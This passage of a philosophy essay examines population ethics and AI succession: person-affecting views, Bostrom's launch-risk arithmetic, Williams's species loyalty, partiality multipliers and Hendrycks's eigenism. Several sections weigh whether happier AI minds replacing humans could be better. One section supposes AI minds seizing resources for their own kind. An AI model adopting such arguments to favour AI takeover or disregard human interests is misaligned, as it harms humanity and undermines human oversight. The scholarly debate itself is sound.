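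It is hard to explain why suffering should count when happiness doesn't. The philosopher Johann Frick compares welfare with promises. We have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make more promises so that we can keep them. Likewise, if we create an AI mind, we have reason to make sure its life goes well. We would fail to do so by creating one whose life is bound to be terrible, but not by creating none.

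Asymmetric views still differ on what happy lives can make up for. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* uses a classification that comes partly from Teruji Thomas. Suppose a company can create a thousand happy AI minds along with one miserable one. On a *very hard* view, it may not go ahead. On a *hard* view, it may if the happy lives are good enough, but not if the project also makes anyone already alive worse off. On a *soft* view, good enough new lives can make the project permissible even then, though never required. The definition of a soft view doesn't limit the harm to existing people, so considerations of welfare alone could permit killing Maya and Tom.

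A hard view protects people alive now but gives future humans very little protection. Thornley describes a case in which there will be no future generations unless one person scratches a finger and feels a small pain. On a hard view, that person must not do it, however many wonderful lives would follow.

### Does AI risk still matter?

Greaves and MacAskill argue that strong longtermism holds on most views in population ethics. On person-affecting views, deflecting asteroids may lose most of its far-future value, but work on AI risk keeps its value because an AI takeover would still leave a large population whose lives we can improve.

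But our choices would also affect which beings live. Suppose ten AI workers would have a welfare of 5 each under a careless ruling AI, and ten different workers would have 50 each under a benevolent one. Nobody gains 45 units if we bring about the better future, because no worker exists in both. On a narrow view, which compares each person's welfare in one future only with their own welfare in the other, the two futures are incomparable.

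Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge this in a footnote and reject narrow views as implausible for that reason. They rely instead on wide views, such as Meacham's, which pair the members of one population with those of another. On such a view, each worker under the careless ruler has a counterpart who is 45 units better off, so the case for longtermism still holds.

Humans can have AI counterparts too, so a wide view may not protect humanity. In the three-futures example, the trillion later humans can be paired with a trillion of the AI minds that would replace them. Each pair gains 9,000, for a total of 9,000 trillion. The eight billion people killed early lose 990 each compared with the humans-only future, or about 8 trillion in total. A wide view that adds up these gains and losses favours replacement by more than a thousand to one. It could avoid this conclusion only by giving extra weight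 to humans or to the worse off.

An asymmetric narrow view supports part of Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion. If the careless ruler's workers would have lives worse than nothing, that counts against creating them, whoever they are. But the view also implies that nothing is lost when a mediocre future full of different people replaces a wonderful one.

Wide views also have a problem with choices made in sequence, which is one half of the argument in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024). Suppose a company must create either an AI mind with a welfare of 1 or a different one with a welfare of 100. A wide view requires it to create the second. But if the company decides about each mind separately, it may create the first, since that life is worth living, and a month later decline to create the second, since nobody has to create happy minds. Two permitted choices then produce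 the outcome that the view forbids in a single choice. If the view instead forbids declining to create the second mind, whether the company must create a happy mind today depends on what it created last month.

### Is it really neutral to add happy lives?

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that we should give up altogether the idea that adding a happy life is neutral. He thinks that if a life full of suffering is bad to create, it is hard to see why a flourishing life isn't good to create. He also uses an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which a woman can have no child, have a child now who will suffer from migraines, or wait and have a different child who won't. If adding a happy life is neutral, having either child is exactly as good as having none. It follows that the two children are equally good to have, but having the child without migraines is plainly better.

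The argument works only if "neutral" means "equally good". If having no child is incomparable with having either child, it doesn't follow that the two children are equally good to have. This answers Broome, but it has the same problem we saw with Worlds 1 and 2. Suppose a project cures everyone's cancer and also adds one happy AI mind. If the added mind makes the new world incomparable with the old one, we can't say that the project made things better.

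One of Thornley's objections applies particularly well to digital minds because it concerns a person who splits in two. In the example, surgeons divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. Both resulting people, Lefty and Righty, have her memories and personality and continue her stream of consciousness.

| | Anna before the split | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | none | none |
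| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

If Lefty and Righty are new people, whose happiness gives us no reason to create them, then a hard view forbids Split A because Anna's own welfare falls from 80 to 70. But Split A looks better for Anna. If only Lefty survived the operation, Anna would have gained a wonderful second stretch of life, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could turn that into a loss.

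Perhaps Lefty and Righty should each count half. Split C is then worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than 80, so Anna shouldn't split. Thornley argues that this is wrong too. Split B is better for Anna than not splitting, since Lefty alone brings the total to 100 and Righty's life is also worth living. Split C is better than Split B, because it is more equal and has more total welfare. So Split C must be better for Anna than not splitting.

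The remaining option is to count both in full. But then we have reason to make happy people after all, provided we do it by splitting. If we add up welfare, a thousand copies whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, outweigh one wonderful life at 100. Avoiding conclusions like this was a large part of the appeal of person-affecting views.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* suggests treating Lefty as Anna's continuation in Split B and Righty as a new person. This would fit the judgement that Split B is good for Anna, but Righty has the same connection to her as Lefty does.

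A better reply is that the problem comes from adding up welfare, or from requiring that we always do what is best. Someone can care about Anna's continuations without thinking that a thousand dull ones must outweigh a wonderful one. But a totalist can make this reply too. As Thornley points out, we can avoid many of total utilitarianism's harshest demands by denying that we must always do what is best, and we don't need a person-affecting view for that.

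The objection leaves one difference in place. An AI mind that a company trains from scratch is not a continuation of anyone, so even if we count Lefty and Righty in full, its happiness gives us no person-affecting reason to create it. This argument does not cover uploaded copies of people alive today.

### The stake of people alive now

Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, argue that some people alive today may have most of their expected welfare in the far future, which they take to begin in 100 years. If medicine stopped ageing and people kept the 0.13% yearly risk of death that Americans face at 30, life expectancy would be about 770 years. With only an 8% chance of getting the treatment, someone who otherwise expects to live 50 more years would have most of their expected years more than a century from now.

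Uploading could raise the stakes much further, but a single long-running simulation isn't enough. If each year's self kept 99% of the previous year's psychology, and we care about future selves in proportion to what they keep, even an endless simulation would be worth only 99 years to the original person. Copying removes that limit if every copy counts. Two simulations that run for three years each would then be better for someone than one that runs for four, and the copies can make further copies. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that even a small chance of such enormous benefits could dominate a person's expected welfare, though they don't claim that any of this is likely to work.

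A person-affecting view can therefore give great weight to the far future. On such a view, an AI succession that killed people with centuries ahead of them would be wrong. But Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that these views imply accepting more existential risk from AI than ordinary longtermism would allow, because faster progress makes life extension more likely to arrive in time for people alive now.

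Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this trade. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, if mortality fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence at once kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

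(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds as long as x is below about 97%. At a 97% risk, people would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, or 42 years on average.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%. With the full 1,400 years but a 3% annual discount rate, Bostrom's medium setting, the same simple model gives about 44%, because later centuries count for little.

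Bostrom's fuller models also allow for delay. In them, waiting makes AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow, the best delay is usually under ten years. In many versions, the best plan is to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for months or a few years while researchers test the actual system.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent, though Bostrom does say that the models don't by themselves imply a policy. A more basic objection is that the calculation ignores extinction as such. A launch that gave everyone alive 1,400 happy years but left them all unable to have children would score exactly as well as one after which humanity continued. Most people and most governments would see an enormous difference between the two.

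In a reply to critics on the LessWrong page for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and suggests that it could be one component of a more complex view. Including it is reasonable, since the deaths that delay would cause are real losses. But the 97% then can't be an estimate of the acceptable risk overall. The paper also sets aside digital minds with moral status, so its figures would be the same whether the AI that killed everyone went on to fill the galaxy with happy minds, miserable ones or none.

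## May humans favour their own kind over happier AI minds?

Many people who dislike the idea of succession want there to be humans in the future because they are human themselves, not because they have added up welfare or asked which particular people would lose out. That preference can rest on either of two claims, which need very different defences.

One claim is that human welfare counts for more than AI welfare from every point of view. If it did, even an AI ought to prefer an hour of human happiness to an equally happy hour of its own. The other claim is that humans have *agent-relative reasons* to favour humans, which arise from an agent's own ties and need not hold for anyone else. For example, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen writes in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022) that he cares more about his wife than about any other person, but doesn't think that she has a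 higher moral status or that everyone else should put her first.

Someone who makes only the agent-relative claim can agree with a totalist about which future is better. A parent who saves their own child from a fire instead of two strangers can admit that one death would have been better than two. Similarly, a person could grant that a galaxy of happy AI minds would be impartially better and still have reason to resist it.

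### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the best-known defence of this position in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He argues that humans are more important to us. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. He rejects the claim that humans matter more from every point of view, because he thinks nothing matters to the universe.

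The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer calls this preference speciesism. He thinks we should consider whether each individual has properties such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why these properties should matter when being human doesn't. If they matter because we value them, being human matters too, because we also value that. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again relies on the idea that some things are important to the universe.

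A utilitarian can reply that welfare matters, whoever has it. Many utilitarians picture an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally, and say that we should try to see things as the observer does. Williams answers that if we really felt all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, we would want to annihilate the planet. That is a good objection to a theory concerned only with suffering, but it is weak against totalism, because an observer of a galaxy of happy AI minds would take in their happiness as well.

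Williams ends with a story about aliens. If they came to destroy us, we would fight back, and few people would see an ethical problem. But suppose they are benevolent and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species causes instability, so they plan to rid us of it painlessly, along with parts of our culture. Some humans collaborate with them and others resist.

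Now suppose these fair-minded aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. The collaborators have agreed to judge everything by principles they share with the aliens, so Williams doesn't see how they could be sure that any reluctance they feel about being removed isn't just one more human prejudice. He thinks the only question left is then "Which side are you on?"

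The story makes a good case that loyalty to one's species is an intelligible ethical reason, which we rarely have to state because no other creature can appeal to a rival loyalty. It doesn't prove the collaborators wrong. It is also persuasive partly because the aliens would remove people who already exist, which most moral views forbid anyway. If humanity instead dwindled peacefully because people chose to have fewer children, the objection to replacement would rest on species loyalty alone.

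### Is human privilege like racial supremacy?

Shulman and Bostrom advise anyone who wants to defend a special privilege for humans to first consider how people have used similar positions to justify oppressing other human groups and abusing animals. That history raises the question of whether favouring humans over digital minds would be any different from a doctrine of racial supremacy.

Calling the preference for humans agent-relative isn't enough to defend it. A white man who says he prefers white people but doesn't think they are better than anyone else is still a racist.

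Williams offers a better answer. Racists who had to justify themselves seldom stopped at "he's black". They added false claims about intelligence or character, which helped to keep the racist system going. People who favour humans don't usually make further claims of this sort, and "she's human" seems to work as a reason by itself. Williams adds that the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, since they can't ask us for a justification. But a man who thinks this about women or people of colour is already prejudiced.

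This last part of Williams's answer to the comparison with racism doesn't apply to AI minds, because they could argue back. Williams himself says that anyone who thought the only question about his aliens was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams's conclusions against Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. One of Savulescu's objections is that Williams relies on internalism, the disputed view that a person's reasons depend on what they already care about. If internalism is true, a human who feels no loyalty to the species may have no loyalty-based reason to resist replacement by AI minds.

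Barnett suspects that longtermists who put human survival first are biased in favour of humans, and asks them for an ethical reason other than that AIs aren't human. Many people would answer by comparing humanity to a family. They wouldn't let anyone sterilise or kill their relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and they wouldn't feel obliged to justify this by listing their relatives' merits. Evolution probably gave us this preference, but that doesn't settle whether to keep it, since evolution also gave us a taste for revenge. Unlike the taste for revenge, love of family is something most people are glad to have when they think it over.

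The comparison less clearly supports favouring humans over AI minds. Shulman and Bostrom consider the principle that we may give more consideration to members of our communities and social lives, which would explain why states help their own citizens before poorer foreigners. But AIs that work as advisers, administrators and personal assistants would be part of our social lives too. Someone might be closer to an AI assistant they had talked to every day for twenty years than to a stranger on another continent. Basing the preference on biological ties instead would exclude an uploaded copy of one's own mother.

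A partialist could say that both kinds of tie count. But partiality mostly justifies helping one's own side first, and does much less to justify harming others. A government may fund its own country's schools before anyone else's, but it may not rob foreigners to pay for them. Similarly, a reason to keep the Earth for humans would not be a reason to enslave AI minds.

### Refusing to create a rival

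The conflict arises only if somebody creates the AI minds. Shulman and Bostrom summarise an argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2010) against creating "posthumans" with greater moral status, power or potential for welfare than humans have. Once they existed, he argues, they would have the strongest claim to scarce resources, and we might have to give them everything. Agar thinks this gives us a moral reason not to create them, though perhaps the reason holds only for humans.

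A couple with enough food for three might decide for a similar reason not to have a second child, but if they do have the child, they can't refuse to feed it. The argument is strong because declining to create AI minds wrongs none of them. But it grants that such minds would have good claims if they existed, so it can't justify favouring humans who already share the world with them. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, people who think creating good lives is important would also regard a future without super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe. A partialist who accepts that must say that humans may choose such a catastrophe.

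Samuel Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) gives a more positive reason. Scheffler argues that we should care about future people largely because of attachments we already have, including a love of humanity, and that we don't need a duty to maximise welfare to explain this. When we value something, we usually want it to last. Someone who loves a musical tradition, for example, hopes people will still be playing the music in a hundred years.

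Whether this counts against succession depends on what people are attached to. A mathematician might be happy for AI minds to carry on proving theorems. A doctor who has spent forty years fighting a childhood disease needs there to be children. Someone who loves humanity itself can't accept a substitute, just as parents wouldn't trade their child for a happier one.

### If AI minds favour AI minds

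If humans may favour humans, AI minds may presumably favour AI minds. Williams quotes the egoist philosopher Max Stirner, who wrote that the tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. This is uncomfortable for a partialist, because if AI minds seized the world's resources for their own kind, humans could fight back but would have no grounds for complaint based on loyalty alone.

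The stronger side would then win. Some contractarian theories, which base morality on what parties would agree to, might give humans a large share while we hold most of the power, but would give us very little once AI minds held it. So humans have good reason to want impartial rules as well, which limit what either side may do for its own. Williams allows that the principles we share with aliens might recommend only a non-aggression pact and living apart.

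The two sides may not be symmetrical, though, because humans are one species, while digital minds may be too varied to feel any common loyalty. An emulation of a human brain, for example, might side with the humans.

### A multiplier of a billion

Suppose a partialist still adds up welfare but multiplies human welfare by a fixed number, M. On the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use, the Milky Way could hold 10³⁶ biological lives or 10⁴⁵ digital ones. If all these lives are equally good, the human future comes out ahead only if

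M × 10³⁶ > 10⁴⁵

so M must be more than a billion. If each AI mind were 100 times as happy as a human, M would have to exceed 100 billion. Smaller futures require less: 10,000 if civilisation stays on Earth, and 1,000 if it stays within the Solar System.

A multiplier of a billion is very hard to defend, because it implies that we should save one human over 900 million AI minds whose lives are just as good.

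Mogensen's paper gives an idea of how much partiality ordinary morality allows. He asks whether we may care less about later generations because they are more distant relatives. Economists often discount future welfare at a fixed yearly rate, and at 1.5% a year, the welfare of someone living 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 as much as ours. Mogensen thinks our descendants should never count for less than strangers do today, so anyone who discounted them this steeply would have to value one of us above 1,710 living strangers. He considers this excessive clan loyalty and finds it plausible that our descendants' welfare should never count for less than 1/500 as much as ours.

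If we borrow 500 as the highest acceptable multiplier, the 10³⁶ humans count as 5 × 10³⁸, and the digital lives still outweigh them two million to one. Even in the Solar System case, the multiplier would have to be twice as high for the humans to match the digital lives.

Mogensen also thinks morality permits much more partiality than it requires. A parent who buys an expensive toy when a cheap one would do, and doesn't give the difference to children in extreme poverty, may be valuing their own child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times as highly as those children's. Most people think this is allowed, but hardly anyone thinks it is a duty. If loyalty to humanity works the same way, humans may resist succession, but those who side with the AI minds may be doing nothing wrong either.

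Family ties also fade with each generation. Mogensen argues that humanity as a whole can have reasons of partiality that its members lack. In his example, Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two mothers can save two of them if they work together. Hiroko alone has no reason to prefer saving Nadezhda's daughter to saving the stranger, and Nadezhda alone has no reason to prefer saving Hiroko's son. But together they have most reason to save their two children. Likewise, everyone in the next generation is a child of present humanity, even though most are strangers to any one of us.

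But nearly all of the 10³⁶ lives are thousands of generations away, where the tie of kinship would be very weak. To favour those distant humans over AI minds, we would need a loyalty to the species that doesn't weaken over generations. Mogensen, writing about time rather than AI, doubts that any tie except kinship is strong enough to make much difference.

Greaves and MacAskill reply to this work in a footnote. They accept that some plausible accounts of partiality give our contemporaries more weight, but think it unlikely that any would discount the far future enough to defeat longtermism. The arithmetic supports them, since even at a weight of 1/500, their main estimate of 10²⁴ future beings would count as much as 2 × 10²¹ contemporaries. However, their reply concerns how much the far future matters and leaves open who should live in it. A partialist could accept it and still devote a career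 to ensuring that the far future is human.

### Reasons that don't grow with numbers

Partialists can do without a multiplier, for example by appealing to rights. A family doesn't have to leave its house just because a larger and happier family would enjoy it more. Rights also protect humans from being killed or robbed, however many AI minds would benefit. But they don't guarantee that there will be future humans, because not having a child doesn't violate that child's rights. Any AI minds that exist would have rights too.

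Another option is to deny that we must always do what is best. In 1982 Scheffler proposed that people may give extra weight to their own projects. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) approximates this with a formula that counts an agent's own welfare M + 1 times and everyone else's once. If M is fixed, the welfare of enough others can still outweigh the agent's own.

Mogensen (2019), in *Staking our future*, defends a permission to choose the worse option that large numbers don't so easily override. He challenges the principle that we must choose the better option when the stakes are high. It might be better for someone to wait and have a happier child later, and this would justify waiting, but it doesn't follow that they must. If that is right, humanity may decline to create 10⁴⁵ happy minds even though creating them would be better, because none of them exists yet to have a claim. The permission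 is much harder to defend once they do exist.

Greaves and MacAskill grant that some permissions may hold whatever the stakes, such as the permission to save one's own child. They think lesser permissions give way when the stakes are high enough, as the freedom to live with one's family can in wartime. They discuss choices about careers and donations, and these examples don't settle which kind a permission to keep the future human would be.

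Loyalty can also give reasons that don't depend on numbers. Someone who wants the Welsh language to survive wants a living community of speakers, and doesn't want it twice as much if the community doubles. Wanting humanity to survive may be similar. But a reason of fixed strength will still be outweighed by 10⁴⁵ lives if the opposing reasons keep growing with the number of lives. So the partialist must also deny that small benefits to enormous numbers of individuals always add up to a stronger reason.

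Greaves and MacAskill object that this would prove too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, yet may have had a duty to fight. They concede that the example differs from some choices between present and future people, which involve leaving identifiable people to die.

A partialist of this kind would be satisfied with a secure future for a few billion people, even if humans didn't own the galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom's offer of 0.01% of all resources to humans might therefore be quite acceptable.

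### Could AI minds be our heirs?

Hendrycks drops the species boundary and makes partiality a matter of degree. On his view, which he calls eigenism, an agent should care about others to the extent that they carry the agent's own "pattern" of memories, values, relationships and projects. The agent, or a whole community, tries to maximise

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the welfare of individual i, and c(i) is that individual's connectedness to the pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1. An egoist sets c at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, and a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone.

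To measure connectedness, Hendrycks treats the pattern as a collection of pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece equally among everyone who carries it. This is a simple case of the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing credit among contributors. Two people who share a private memory each get half the credit for it, while a billion people who know the same language each get almost none. All the shares together add up to at most 1, however large the population.

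Suppose a community has 100 humans, each with a welfare of 10, and only they carry the 60% of its pattern that is distinctive. 900 AI minds would also carry the other 40%, which is generic, such as language and common knowledge.

| World | Humans' total connectedness | AI minds' total connectedness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |
| Humans and AI minds with a welfare of 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 6.76 |
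| Humans and AI minds with a welfare of 100 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 42.4 |
| AI minds only, with a welfare of 100 | 0 | 0.40 | 40 |

Adding 900 barely happy minds makes things worse, because they take most of the credit for the generic part away from happier humans. Hendrycks uses this result to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living would outweigh a smaller number of very happy ones. But the result holds only when the added minds are less happy than the humans. If they are happier, adding them is an improvement, and replacing all the humans with them gives four times the value of the humans-only world.

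More generally, an AI-only world beats a humans-only world whenever

(share of the pattern that AI minds carry) × (how many times happier they are) > 1

If AI minds are 100 times as happy as humans, as in Hong's example, they need to carry just over 1% of the pattern, which seems easy for systems trained on human writing. Their number makes no difference, so a single one would be enough. Eigenism therefore handles Parfit's enormous population much better than it handles Nozick's utility monster.

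Hendrycks argues that the mayor of Chicago shouldn't sell the city's parks to power a machine whose bliss is thousands of times as intense as ours, because the machine has no connection to the city. This argument holds if the connection is exactly zero. But if the machine had learned from Chicago's newspapers, it would have a small connection to the city. Because its bliss is so intense, giving that bliss a fraction of a percent of the weight given to residents' happiness might be enough to justify the sale.

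The theory does give some reason to keep humans, since the mixed world scores 42.4 and the AI-only world 40. But if the humans' resources could raise each AI mind's welfare from 100 to 107, the AI-only world would again score higher.

Hendrycks also suggests a variant that uses the logarithm of welfare for irreplaceable people. As a person's welfare approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no benefit to others could make up for destroying that person. But the full formula, which also covers negative welfare, uses ln(w + 1), where w is welfare. This equals 0 when welfare is 0, so the unlimited penalty disappears.

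The measure also gives odd results for humans. A newborn or a hermit carries little of a community's distinctive pattern, so either might count for less than a popular chatbot. Hendrycks presents the measure as a starting point and says there may be better measures.

The idea behind the formula is more persuasive than the formula itself. If we want to pass on our culture, our projects and the memory of people we loved, then some AI minds could be our heirs. An AI that had lived with a family for three generations might preserve more of what the family cared about than a biological descendant a million years from now. On this view, a takeover by AIs with no ties to us would be a much greater loss than a gradual succession by AIs that had grown up among us. So Hendrycks wants AIs to have little autonomy until they have become part of human society.

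He also hopes to give AI minds a reason to protect humans. If an AI shared years of private history with particular people, part of its pattern would exist only in them, and harming them would damage something it valued. Its partiality would then extend to some humans. But this depends on the AI caring about its pattern, and even then it would have much less reason to protect people it had never met.
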